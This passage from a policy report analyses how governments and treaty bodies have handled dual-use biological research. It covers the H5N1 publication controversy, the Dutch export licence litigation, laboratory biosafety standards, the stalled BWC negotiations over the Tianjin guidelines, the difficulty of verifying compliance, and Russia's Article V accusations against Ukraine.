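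It is difficult to tell how much the revisions contributed to the reversal. According to Charatsis's *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, a legal analysis of the case, they seem only to have changed the wording and put more emphasis on the value of the work. The board cited new information and "key clarifications", but some of that information was secret, so outsiders cannot judge how strong it was. The majority also gave as a reason their fear that other countries would see the United States as withholding information that could protect public health, when preparing for a pandemic depended on those countries' cooperation, including their willingness to share virus samples.

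Michael Osterholm, one of the six, complained in a letter that the vote had "kicked the can down the road". Fouchier had told the March meeting about further results of the same kind, so the board would soon face the same choice, according to CTV News. On 20 April, NIH director Francis Collins announced that he and the health secretary had accepted the majority's advice.

### The Dutch export licence

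The American decision did not free Fouchier to publish, because the Dutch government considered the manuscript an export. Officials in The Hague had been surprised by the American debate and found that they had no law for reviewing a scientific paper. In *Gain-of-Function Debate*, van der Bruggen (2015) told a meeting of experts from BWC states that export control was the only instrument available. European Union (EU) rules controlled the export of listed pathogens, including H5N1, and of the technology for producing them, so Fouchier needed a licence to send detailed information about the virus to an American journal.

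Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export permit, though he risked up to six years in prison. "We simply will never apply for an export permit on a scientific manuscript," he said, according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*.

On 23 April the government invited thirty experts to The Hague to discuss the risks and benefits of publication. The two journals, WHO, the European Commission, officials from six countries and the small United Nations unit that supports the BWC took part. In May the state secretary for economic affairs, Henk Bleker, told the Tweede Kamer that the meeting was meant to help the Dutch government form a view, not to reach conclusions. The decision remained a national one, although the Convention's own staff had taken part in the discussion.

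Fouchier applied under protest the next day and received his licence three days later. Bleker (2012) named two considerations in his short letter to parliament: the American board's favourable advice and the American government's decision to follow it. The Netherlands had insisted on its own review but relied heavily on the American one. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper that spring, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June 2012.

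Erasmus Medical Center, Fouchier's employer, went to court anyway to challenge the principle. EU law exempted "basic scientific research", which it defined as work "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective", and information "in the public domain". Fouchier's side relied on both exemptions, arguing that he had wanted to learn how flu viruses come to spread through the air and had used methods that others had published years before. The government answered that the individual experiments had practical goals and that the known methods had produced new results.

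In September 2013 the district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. The judges held that showing how a flu virus could adapt to spread between mammals was a practical goal, and that the team's choices had led to something entirely new. They read the exemptions narrowly because the main purpose of the EU rules was to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The judges also found that scientists had no right to decide for themselves whether their work was basic research, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. They accepted that licensing could delay science but gave more weight to security.

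In mid-2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that judgment without deciding who was right. Erasmus had received its licence without conditions, so it had nothing to gain from the case, and the lower court should not have heard it. The government took the outcome as support for its approach. Van der Bruggen, a political scientist who had worked on biosecurity for the Dutch academy of sciences, told the BWC meeting that August that the legal basis for licensing publications was still unclear. In the Arms Control Law interview *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), he said the common opinion was that scientists still had to apply for a licence, and that anyone who objected should go to court before applying.

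### Why the answers differed

These groups considered the same experiments but answered different questions. The American board asked whether a hostile reader could use the papers, and how that risk compared with the benefits. The Geneva group asked how to get useful data to health laboratories. The Haarlem judges asked whether the state could demand a licence, a much narrower question than whether it should forbid publication. The Amsterdam judges asked only whether Erasmus still had a case. A group of flu specialists and a group of arms control officials could each answer its own question correctly and still give the editor of *Science* opposite instructions.

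The law also differed between the United States and Europe. American export rules exempt "fundamental research", meaning basic or applied science whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely. Research loses the exemption if a sponsor may hold back the results for commercial or security reasons. The H5N1 researchers had always meant to publish, and no contract prevented them. In Charatsis's view, the First Amendment, which protects free speech, also entitled them to publish without prior restraint. This helps explain why American officials made a request while Dutch officials could threaten prosecution.

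| | European Union rules, as the Haarlem court read them | United States rules |
|---|---|---|
| What takes a study outside export control | It has no specific practical aim | The authors are free to publish it |
| Result for the H5N1 work | Licence needed | No licence needed |
| Main weakness | The line between basic and applied work is blurred | A dangerous result is exempt if nobody restricts it |

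Neither the American nor the European test measures danger. Under the American test, scientists don't need permission if they intend to share their results with everyone, even though the advisory board had worried about exactly that kind of sharing. Charatsis points out that commercial secrecy is poor evidence of a threat, and that a lack of it doesn't show that research is safe. The European test depends largely on how scientists describe their work. Fouchier called his study basic research but also said it would help with surveillance, vaccines and drugs, and both descriptions were reasonable.

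Even within the EU, governments interpreted the same wording differently. Germany and Britain, then a member, came closer to the American distinction between open and proprietary research. Erasmus argued that no other member state would have demanded a licence, but the Haarlem court dismissed the point as hypothetical. Applying the Dutch reading consistently would have taken a lot of work. The European Society for Virology estimated that Dutch scientists alone wrote about 100 papers a year containing information on listed pathogens. A paper in a Dutch journal would formally have needed no licence, van der Bruggen said, even though readers outside Europe could have it within minutes.

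### Sharing the details with only some readers

Most of the people involved would have liked to give the public the conclusions and trusted specialists the rest. In December 2011 the American government had promised to arrange this. In March 2012 the Dutch ministers listed it as one of four options, along with full publication, partial publication and no publication. That month NSABB's members, including the six dissenters, again called for a system of controlled access, even though most of them no longer wanted to use one for these two papers.

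The Geneva group had worked out that such a system would need someone to set the criteria for access and an organisation to apply them. The recipients would work in animal health as well as human medicine, in many countries, and each would have to receive the data securely and keep it confidential under its own national law. Governments would also have to settle who was liable for a leak. The group thought these problems could not be solved in the time available, and that solving them for later cases would take international agreement.

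Partial withholding therefore failed because there was no concrete rule for it. People in Washington, Geneva and The Hague generally wanted to keep dangerous details from the wrong people, but nobody had agreed on who should receive them. Meanwhile, the altered viruses already existed and natural H5N1 was still infecting birds. Without selective sharing, the choice was between telling everyone and telling nobody, and the Geneva group's urgency about natural outbreaks favoured telling everyone.

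### Whether secrecy works

Withholding research can help even if the information eventually gets out. A delay gives health agencies time to prepare, and leaving out a method limits its misuse to people with the skill to reconstruct it. Publication, like the release of an AI model's weights, also cannot be undone, so an editor who is unsure may lose less by waiting.

Opponents of restricting publication reply that other scientists will rediscover suppressed findings. The H5N1 dispute gave some support to this, because two teams on different continents had obtained similar results at about the same time by different methods. Censoring one paper would not have suppressed the finding. The most important fact, that such results were possible, had been public since the conference in Malta, before any board had seen a manuscript.

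That evidence is weaker than it looks, however. The two teams were among the most experienced flu laboratories anywhere, and both had NIH money. Their success shows that experts can rediscover an expert's result, but it doesn't prove that a small group with bad intentions and little training could. The Geneva group's position also contained some tension, because if any competent scientist could fill in the missing details, health laboratories had less need of the full papers. The argument for publishing is strongest if many of the people doing surveillance were not specialists who could have filled the gaps, but then many would-be attackers could not have filled them either. Secrecy probably delays unskilled attackers more than a state with its own virologists, though the length of the delay is a guess in either case.

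### Horsepox and the rules of 2026

In the next prominent case, the journal had no government board to advise it. In January 2018 *PLOS ONE* published a paper by researchers at the University of Alberta in Canada, who had made live horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox that scientists thought had vanished from nature. The team hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine, and an American drug company had paid for the work. Critics feared that the paper would help someone recreate smallpox, which has been extinct in the wild since the late 1970s. The journal's own committee on dual-use research decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. As with H5N1, the news that the virus could be made had come out months earlier.

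American oversight of dual-use research did not apply to the Alberta team's project, which was privately funded and carried out in a Canadian laboratory. Recreating an extinct agent is now one of the seven outcomes that can rule out federal money under the American policy of July 2026, but that restriction would not have stopped the team either.

The U.S. government relies on persuasion to influence what journals publish. Under the 2026 policy, journals "should consider" setting up review procedures for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, and editors "could consider" stricter scrutiny than ordinary peer review. If a journal tells authors to identify such work in their cover letters, they must also describe their precautions. The firmer controls apply earlier, at the funding stage. Agencies can make limits on information a condition of funding, and a project's safety plan can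 include warning a publisher before the manuscript arrives. This approach follows NSABB's 2012 advice to identify sensitive research early rather than when a paper is ready to print.

Congress has had stronger options before it for years. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013) described compulsory federal review before publication and licences for researchers allowed to see the results, but cautioned that such measures might reduce the number and quality of studies. The National Academies' *Policies Governing Dual-Use Research in the Life Sciences Are Fragmented* (2017) reported that most life scientists seemed to know little about biosecurity, so relying on authors to report risks also has limits.

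The Dutch government did not set up a permanent review body either. In September 2012 ministers admitted to the lower house of parliament that they had no policy for dual-use research at any stage, from grant application to publication. The Dutch academy of sciences proposed a small standing board that researchers could consult throughout a project. The government rejected the idea in October 2014, saying its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen objected that both offices were part of the government and that dual-use research raises questions beyond export.

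## Setting common laboratory standards and codes of conduct

Governments allow similar viruses into very different laboratories, and the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have spent years arguing over one sentence about a voluntary code of conduct. Laboratory safety should be easier to agree on than funding or publication, because microbiologists everywhere face the same hazards and use much the same equipment, and WHO has published common guidance for them since 1983.

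### What the standards require

Most countries sort laboratories into four biosafety levels, each with more barriers than the one below. Level 1, for microbes that rarely make healthy people ill, needs little more than an ordinary room with a sink. At level 2, staff restrict entry and use a biosafety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure that draws air away from the worker, for any work likely to spray droplets. Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious disease when people breathe them in. Staff open samples only in cabinets, and fans pull air into the laboratory so that it does not drift into the corridor. At level 4, staff handle microbes such as Ebola virus either in sealed suits with their own air supply or through gloves fixed to a closed cabinet.

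WHO also sorted microbes into four risk groups, and many laboratory managers matched group numbers to laboratory levels, so that a group 3 microbe went to a level 3 laboratory. The fourth edition of WHO's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, published in 2020, moved away from this. A laboratory now estimates how likely its planned work is to cause an exposure or release and how bad the result would be, decides how much risk is acceptable, chooses precautions to match, and reviews them as the work changes. WHO groups the precautions into core requirements (which should be enough for most work), heightened control measures, and maximum containment.

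The new risk-based method makes sense for a single laboratory. Testing a patient's sample for a virus is much less dangerous than growing large amounts of the same virus. High containment is also expensive to maintain, and a level 3 laboratory with broken fans may be less safe than a simpler one with well-trained staff. But under the old method, two countries could at least compare numbers. Now two competent laboratories can assess the same project and reach different conclusions, and WHO does not normally check either one.

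The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, published ISO 35001, a standard for managing biological risks, in 2019. Under it, an organisation that handles dangerous biological materials must assign responsibility for them, identify hazards, train staff, investigate incidents, audit itself and correct what it finds. It can hire an outside auditor to certify that it does so. The standard does not assign containment levels to microbes, so a certified laboratory could still handle a virus at the wrong level.

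In 2024 the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states meet, adopted a resolution urging governments to strengthen their oversight of laboratory biosafety and biosecurity and asking WHO to help them. The Assembly can adopt binding regulations, as it has for the reporting of disease outbreaks, but its resolutions are only recommendations.

| Instrument | What it settles | Who must follow it |
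|---|---|---|
| WHO manual, 2020 | How to assess a risk and choose precautions | Nobody, unless a national law or a funder adopts it |
| ISO 35001, 2019 | How an organisation manages biological risk | Organisations that choose it, or whose regulators or funders require it |
| World Health Assembly resolution, 2024 | What governments should do about oversight | Nobody, legally |
| National law, such as the British regulations of 2014 | Containment measures and permission to start | Laboratories in that country |

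Article IV of the BWC obliges states to prevent biological weapons on their territory but does not mention laboratory standards, and in 2011 the parties only recognised the value of voluntary ones.

### The same kind of virus at two levels

Work on bat coronaviruses before the COVID-19 pandemic shows how much national practice can differ. Ralph Baric's group at the University of North Carolina and Shi Zhengli's at the Wuhan Institute of Virology both studied live bat viruses related to the one that causes SARS, and the two scientists co-wrote a 2015 paper on them. Baric's laboratory handled such viruses at biosafety level 3. Shi told *Science* in July 2020 that her institute did its coronavirus research at levels 2 and 3, and her group's papers describe growing live SARS-like viruses at level 2.

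Chinese rules set containment by the known hazard of each microbe, so the SARS virus ranked high but a newly discovered relative that had made nobody ill did not. Baric, who criticised the practice after the pandemic began, gave more weight to what the viruses might do. Shi's group had reported in 2013 that one of them could enter human cells, which makes biosafety level 2 hard to defend. But no international rule assigned these viruses a level, so the choice did not break one.

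The difference in containment does not settle how the pandemic began. According to *China, Pakistan Press BWC on New Guidelines* (Bugos, 2021), US intelligence agencies were still divided in August 2021 over whether the cause was natural exposure to an infected animal or a laboratory incident. Laboratory practice converged quickly once scientists had identified the virus behind COVID-19. WHO advised laboratories to grow it only under heightened containment, and China required level 3 or above. Governments seem to find it easier to agree on how to handle a microbe after it has killed people than when it is only a potential threat.

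The United States now tries to close gaps in laboratory standards on its own, by requiring foreign laboratories to meet its standards as a condition of funding. The BWC parties have instead sought a common code of conduct.

### Drafting the Tianjin guidelines

A code of conduct sets out scientists' responsibilities wherever they work. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention accepted the general idea in 2006, when their review conference recognised "the importance of codes of conduct" by consensus and called on states to encourage them. *The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2022), a working paper by China and Pakistan for a later conference, records this.

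China and Pakistan proposed a draft code of conduct in 2015, according to slides by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023). They submitted a model code by Tianjin University scholars to the 2016 review conference and another paper in 2018. That June, the Chinese government and the BWC's support staff held a seminar on the draft in Tianjin, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

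Scientists then took over most of the work on the text from diplomats. From January 2021, Tianjin University and the Johns Hopkins centre turned it into guiding principles with the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of about 140 science academies that includes the US National Academy of Sciences. They kept in close touch with the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry. About 20 experts from several continents reviewed the drafts at two online workshops in April and May. Ljupčo Gjorgjinski, a North Macedonian diplomat who had chaired the BWC parties' 2018 meeting, suggested naming the principles after Tianjin. The Partnership endorsed them on 8 July 2021, after one of its committees reviewed them and its steering committee approved them.

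The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists consist of ten principles:

1. **Ethical standards:** use biology for peaceful purposes and guard against its misuse.
2. **Laws and norms:** know and observe the relevant rules, including the ban on biological weapons.
3. **Responsible conduct:** be aware that research may have hostile uses.
4. **Research participants:** protect the welfare of the people and animals under study.
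5. **Research process:** consider biosecurity at every stage and put oversight in place.
6. **Education and training:** keep staff up to date on law and ethics.
7. **Dissemination:** balance benefit against harm when publishing.
8. **Public engagement:** explain the science and answer public concerns.
9. **Institutions:** keep equipment and expertise from misuse, and monitor risks.
10. **International cooperation:** share good practice and help respond to threats.

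The guidelines are clear about only one of the four parts of a concrete rule, the activity covered, which is all work that includes biological science. They apply to funders and managers as well as researchers. They set no threshold above which a project needs special care. Each institution chooses its own "appropriate mechanisms" for oversight, and no outsider checks them. The drafters encouraged governments and laboratories to incorporate "elements" of the text, so a university could adopt the principle on training and leave out the one on publication.

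The principles would not have resolved any of the disputes over flu or coronaviruses. In 2012, the members of the American advisory board who voted to publish Ron Fouchier's full paper and the six who voted against had all tried to balance benefit against harm, as the seventh principle recommends. The laboratories in Wuhan and North Carolina could both say they had considered the risks at every stage. Although the text describes accidents as "equally important", it also concentrates on deliberate misuse, so it has nothing on containment.

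This looseness was intentional. The InterAcademy Partnership describes the principles as "inherently adaptable" because institutions in very different countries were supposed to build their own codes from them. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2022) had argued to the 2022 review conference that the life sciences had no broadly accepted biosecurity principles at all. Ten general principles that both Chinese and American scientists supported were a real achievement by comparison.

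### From "endorse" to "acknowledge"

China presented the guidelines to the BWC parties in September 2021. Lentzos writes in *Biological weapon disarmament and non-proliferation*, a survey of that year's diplomacy, that many states spoke in favour of having the next review conference endorse them. In April 2022 China and Pakistan, now with Brazil as a co-sponsor, asked the conference to endorse the guidelines, encourage people to use them voluntarily, and have the parties share their experience of spreading them at meetings over the following years.

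The scientists also campaigned for endorsement. Cicero, Yuan and colleagues (2022), from Johns Hopkins and Tianjin, published *The Biological Weapons Convention should endorse the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*. According to Tianjin University, the Chinese foreign ministry sponsored an event in Geneva on 29 November, the conference's second day, to seek endorsement, with the Johns Hopkins centre and the InterAcademy Partnership as co-organisers.

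The conference ended on 16 December with a final document that did not mention the guidelines. Endorsing them had broad support, but negotiators removed the endorsement to try to reach consensus, along with a proposed database for assistance after an attack and every reference to gender. This account comes from CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023), one of the daily reports Richard Guthrie has written on BWC meetings since 2006. *What's Next?* (2023), from the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, also lists the guidelines among the proposals delegates abandoned. Neither report identifies the state or states that objected.

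China brought the guidelines back in the Working Group, which also decides by consensus. The wording has become weaker since the original request:

| Date | Wording | Status |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | "endorse" | Request by China, Pakistan and Brazil |
| December 2022 | No mention | Final document of the review conference |
| October 2025 | "welcome" | Chair's draft report |
| August 2026 | "acknowledge" | Draft report under negotiation |

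The October 2025 text of the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) would have had states welcome the guidelines as "one of the useful models for voluntary use". When delegates read through it that December, the United States said it could not accept a paragraph that endorsed these guidelines "without mentioning any others", according to CBW Events' *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). Guthrie's account uses the word "endorsed", which suggests that delegates took even "welcome" as approval.

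The sentence came up again on Monday 17 August 2026, the opening day of the Working Group's ninth session. The chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, wanted to turn passages that delegates had accepted in informal talks into formally agreed text, but delegations objected to the first one. After one complete reading, he began another so that delegations could explain their difficulties. CBW Events' *WG9* (2026) lists the guidelines among its examples of these difficulties.

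The United States proposed deleting the sentence that referred to the guidelines. Russia suggested that it was "tangentially opposed" to the American position. Iran wanted the Group to "take note" of the guidelines instead of acknowledging them. China answered that earlier text had used "endorse" and that it could not accept anything weaker than "acknowledge".

The choice of verb matters to diplomats. Endorsing a document means supporting its contents, while welcoming it means expressing approval without committing to it. Acknowledging it means recognizing that it exists and perhaps that it deserves attention. Taking note of it is weaker still. In 2001 the UN General Assembly declared that in its own resolutions "take note" means neither approval nor disapproval. Iran's proposal would therefore have kept the guidelines' name in the report but removed any sign that the parties approved of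 them.

Meyer asked several delegations why they had accepted passages in informal talks and then rejected them in the formal meeting. He told them, "We are paid to find language that can be accepted for everybody," and ended the day early. By the close of the session on 21 August, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Guthrie's reports on the rest of that week do not mention a compromise on the guidelines. The last session before the Group's mandate expires is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026.

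### Why a voluntary text stalled

The simplest explanation is that the guidelines had become a Chinese project and the United States did not want to give China the credit. Chinese institutions presented them that way. Tianjin University called them the first international biosecurity initiative named after a Chinese city and "featuring Chinese solutions". After the 2022 conference, a foreign ministry spokeswoman described them as "put forward by China", according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2022). A delegate reading these statements would hardly have known that an American university had helped write the guidelines.

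American officials were already cautious in 2021. The State Department told Bugos that the academies' endorsement was "an excellent first step", but did not comment on China's presentation of the guidelines to the BWC. That April, the department had reported concerns about toxin research at Chinese military medical institutions, and the two governments were arguing over the origin of COVID-19.

Rivalry cannot fully explain the US objection, because in 2022 the United States argued for endorsing the same ten principles. Guthrie cites the reversal as a reminder that political change at home affects positions at the BWC, and a new administration had taken office in January 2025. In August 2026 the United States was also isolated on other points, including whether donors other than member states could pay for cooperation projects, so its objection may stem as much from a general wariness of new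 international commitments as from rivalry with China.

The demand to mention other guidelines fits the view that Washington disliked singling out this text. The chair's draft already called it only "one of" the useful models, and negotiators could have named others, such as the InterAcademy Partnership's 2005 biosecurity principles. By August 2026, though, the Americans were asking to delete the reference, and Guthrie's report gives no reason.

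Another possible explanation is that some states feared a voluntary code would replace verification, the procedures by which states or inspectors check that others keep the treaty. Some delegations raised a similar concern at the 2022 BWC conference, where they wanted to play down voluntary transparency measures because they saw them as a distraction from comprehensive verification, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth BWC Review Conference* (2022). But they were discussing other measures, such as visits between laboratories, not the guidelines.

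Individual states' positions do not fit this explanation well either. China, Russia and Iran had all called for a legally binding agreement on verification, as Lentzos records, yet China sponsored the guidelines and Russia resisted deleting them. The United States has opposed such an agreement since 2001, so it had no reason to worry that a voluntary code would replace one. Only Iran's preference for "take note" is consistent with that fear, and Guthrie does not report Iran's reasons. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Iran and Russia had announced a week before the session that they would cooperate more closely on the BWC, but they did not take the same position on the guidelines.

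Russia did have a related concern, and in December 2025 it wanted the Working Group's report to distinguish clearly between obligations and voluntary steps. Western European delegations replied that anything states were only "encouraged" to do was obviously not an obligation, and that adding "voluntary" might weaken the encouragement. This disagreement affected much of the report. Russia's concern is a poor reason to reject the Tianjin guidelines, whose sponsors had always called them voluntary.

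The guidelines' lack of content does not seem to be what delegations objected to either. If they had found the guidelines too vague, someone would presumably have proposed firmer wording, but the recorded proposals were to name other guidelines, use a weaker verb or delete the sentence. The parties did not reject codes of conduct in general, since the paragraph before the disputed sentence in the October 2025 draft encouraged states to develop or update voluntary codes, without naming one. Vagueness probably did harm indirectly by making the guidelines easy to give up, because no government would lose anything practical if the sentence disappeared. Guthrie described the outcome of the 2022 conference as "consensus by deletion" in CBW Events' *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023).

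The change in American policy is therefore the best-supported explanation for the dispute since 2025, while the 2022 failure remains unexplained. Russia blocked a different part of the final document, but that does not show that it caused that failure.

The scientists and the diplomats were also asked for different kinds of approval. The academies had to decide whether the principles were sound, and a committee could do that on behalf of 140 members. A BWC endorsement would have added no duty and very little guidance, and laboratories could use the principles without it. It would mainly have given one state's initiative the authority of the treaty, and any party could block that under the consensus rule.

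## Checking that research is peaceful

Neither the WHO manual nor the Tianjin guidelines gives one government a way to find out what happens in another's laboratories. That would require verification, which the Biological Weapons Convention does not routinely provide and which its parties have argued about for more than thirty years.

The gap affects research rules as well as weapons. A government that limits its own laboratories wants to know that its rivals are doing the same, which is unusually hard to check in biology.

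### Why inspections reveal less in biology

Nuclear inspectors can compare the uranium or plutonium at a site with the amount in its records and treat a shortfall as a warning. Littlewood and Lentzos (2024) argue in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* that such accounting will not work for the BWC, because its ban depends on purpose, not on particular things or amounts. Microbes also reproduce, so a laboratory can grow a large stock from a single vial and later destroy it. An inspector who finds a small, correctly recorded collection therefore learns little about what the staff made last year or could make next month.

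Inspectors visiting a laboratory that works on anthrax might find vaccinated staff, a fermenter for growing bacteria, a freeze-dryer, and a chamber in which animals breathe in spores. A team could need all of these to test a vaccine against inhaled anthrax or to develop a weapon. The inspectors can ask whether the quantities fit the stated purpose, but the answer depends on how many experiments the team says it plans. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, writes that some specialists increasingly think true verification may be impossible for this reason.

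History only partly supports them. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments responsible for the treaty's official records, yet it ran a vast weapons programme under the cover of civilian drug research. Western governments began to learn the programme's scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

Inspectors in Iraq had more success. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq told UN teams that its plant at Al Hakam made animal feed. The inspectors found that the country had imported tonnes more growth medium, the nutrients bacteria feed on, than its hospitals could have used. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological programme. Counting materials can therefore help, even in biology. But the inspectors needed four years and sweeping powers, which the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country and few governments would accept voluntarily.

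### How doubt discourages restraint

Suppose that State A and State B are rivals, that both develop vaccines in military laboratories, and that both would be safer if neither made pathogens more dangerous to test the vaccines. Each can see the other's buildings but not the purpose of its experiments. If State A stops and State B secretly continues, State A may have no defence against what State B has made. State A can't tell whether State B has stopped, so it continues. State B reasons the same way and treats State A's work as grounds for its own, so both can continue even if neither government wants a weapon.

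American projects of the late 1990s show how suspicious defensive research can look from outside. US agencies secretly built a small germ plant in Nevada from commercially available equipment, to find out whether terrorists could do the same, and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. When the *New York Times* reported the projects in September 2001, officials called them defensive, and they may well have been right. But if Americans had discovered the same projects in Russia, they would have doubted Moscow's assurance that the work was defensive.

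Governments sometimes restrict their own work even when they doubt that rivals' research is peaceful. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, and it restricted gain-of-function grants in 2014 and 2026 without requiring other governments to restrict theirs. An escaped virus endangers the country that made it whatever its rivals do, so a government has its own reasons to limit risky civilian work. Suspicion of rivals therefore explains little of the disagreement over university flu experiments, but much more of the reluctance to give up defence projects or open them to foreigners.

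### The protocol of 1995 to 2001

In 1991 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention asked a group of government experts to study possible ways of checking compliance. Three years later they set up the Ad Hoc Group, open to every party, to negotiate a legally binding protocol. The talks began in 1995, and by spring 2001 the chair, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have created a permanent organisation with three main tools:

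| Tool | How it would have worked |
|---|---|
| Declarations | Each state would report every year on its biological defence work, its highest-containment laboratories, its vaccine plants and certain other sites |
| Visits | Inspectors would visit some declared sites, many of them chosen at random, with about two weeks' notice, and the host would control access |
| Investigations | A state that suspected a breach could ask for inspectors to examine a site or an unusual outbreak, subject to a decision by a council of member states |

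In July 2001 the United States rejected the protocol's text and said redrafting could not fix it. American officials argued that inspectors would see too little to catch a determined cheat, so visits would not increase confidence that states were keeping the treaty. They also thought visits could expose the secrets of drug companies and of the military's defences against germ weapons, and they feared the protocol would weaken export controls.

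Supporters replied that nobody had expected visits to prove a country innocent. Under the protocol, a government with a secret programme would have had to declare the site and prepare for visitors, or hide it, which would itself have been a breach, and risk exposure. Either choice is harder than running a programme when no one has to declare anything. Supporters also pointed out that hosts could protect secrets by covering equipment and closing off rooms, and that drug companies already admit medicines inspectors. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because medicines inspectors work for regulators the companies know, while an international team might include citizens of a rival state.

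The American objections were also hard to satisfy together, because longer visits at shorter notice would have caught more cheating but exposed more secrets. Tóth's text was a compromise, so it was open to both complaints. The Ad Hoc Group's negotiations ended without a protocol, and the parties did not formally take up verification again for two decades.

### Yearly reports in place of inspections

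The parties were left with their confidence-building measures, which they had expanded in 1991. Every year, each government fills in forms about its high-containment laboratories, biological defence programmes, unusual outbreaks, publications, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants. A government can tick a box if it has nothing new to declare. According to a United Nations transcript of a briefing in August 2025, the parties last changed the forms in 2011, and then only slightly.

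These reports are "politically binding", and *BWC Confidence-Building Measures* links the historically low participation to disagreement among governments over whether that phrase obliges them to report or only encourages them to. In every year before 2021, fewer than half of the parties reported. In 2022, 99 of the 184 parties did, or 53.8% (Zanders, 2023, *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*). Daniel Feakes, the head of the treaty's small support unit, told delegates in August 2025 that the trend was still positive, especially in the number of governments reporting for the first time (CBW Events, 2025).

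More reports alone would not show that research is peaceful. Governments choose what to disclose, and one with an illegal programme would leave it out. No one has the job of comparing a country's reports from one year to the next, or with its scientific publications. Most outsiders cannot do it either, because a report stays confidential unless the government that wrote it allows publication. The reports are still useful to a state that reads them carefully, since it can ask about a gap or a sudden change. In August 2026 delegates were still trying to balance new reporting proposals against other transparency measures, and the diplomat leading the talks on the subject reported only "slight progress", according to CBW Events (2026).

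### What delegates mean by verification

The parties do not agree on what verification would have to achieve. Between August 2020 and July 2021, researchers at Johns Hopkins University interviewed 16 national delegations and 20 independent experts online about how states could become more certain that others were keeping the treaty. The interviewees represented 20 countries on six continents, and the researchers promised not to attribute their remarks. The researchers thought "verification" had become too contentious a word for a useful conversation, so they framed the interviews around "assurance" and deliberately defined it loosely. They asked each interviewee to define verification, compliance, confidence, monitoring and strengthening, and then to say which measures would help.

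Interviewees gave the widest range of answers about verification. For some it meant concrete evidence that a country was doing nothing forbidden, and they accepted that biology could not supply this. Others meant a continuing flow of information that would reduce doubt without removing it. One delegation believed that the protocol negotiations had already settled the definition. Another complained that some delegations used the ambiguity deliberately to confuse or antagonise others. Interviewees also disagreed about whether inspectors should check that a country's declarations were accurate, that it was obeying the ban on weapons, or that it was also meeting its other duties, such as peaceful cooperation under Article X.

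These differences help explain the 2001 dispute. An American official who thinks compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention cannot be verified and a European who thinks it can may expect inspectors to find the same things, and disagree only about whether those findings would be enough.

Interviewees agreed more on practical steps. Most supported some measures to increase certainty even without a protocol, and several who wanted a binding one thought gradual progress was better than a stalemate. Many wanted someone to analyse the yearly reports. Several also wanted states to use Article V consultations more routinely, because requests had been so rare that making one had come to seem like an accusation.

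The study is better evidence of the range of opinion than of how many governments hold each view. The researchers sent invitations to more than 90 addresses, and people willing to discuss compromise may have been more likely to accept. A delegate who is privately open to a measure also does not commit a government to it. The interviews ended seven months before Russia invaded Ukraine, and Russia then used Article V to make an accusation.

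### The accusations against Ukraine

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure former weapons sites and to give their scientists peaceful work. In 2005 the US Defense Department and Ukraine's health ministry signed an agreement to stop dangerous pathogens and expertise from spreading. Soon after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, it claimed that the US money had paid for military biological research in Ukrainian laboratories.

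Russia circulated documents that it said its forces had captured and described as classified. Zanders notes that many of the details had been on public websites for years, including that of the US embassy in Kyiv. Ukrainian scientists had also destroyed pathogen samples on advice from WHO, which wanted to prevent an accidental release if the laboratories came under attack. Russia presented this destruction as a cover-up.

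In June 2022 Russia sent the United States a list of questions and asked for answers within ten days. The United States replied that the attached documents were barely readable and promised a response within 30 days of receiving legible copies. Russia refused and on 29 June asked for a formal consultative meeting under Article V, only the second in the treaty's history. At the first, in 1997, Cuba accused the United States of releasing a crop pest from an aircraft, and the chair concluded that the technical complexity and the passage of time made a definite answer impossible.

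Eighty-nine parties took part in the 2022 meeting, held in Geneva mainly from 5 to 9 September. Russia argued that the Ukrainian projects had a military purpose and that most of its questions had gone unanswered. Ukraine and the United States defended the projects as peaceful cooperation and answered the questions they had received in advance, but Russia kept raising new ones. On 5 September, delegates discovered that Russia was already collecting signatures for a statement deploring the outcome.

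Russia failed to persuade most participants, although China and a few other states supported it. Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, spoke vaguely or said nothing. *In the Crosshairs of Geopolitical Tensions* (Lentzos and Francese, 2023) suggests that these governments may have been avoiding a choice between the two great powers, or protesting against both. The meeting ended without agreed conclusions.

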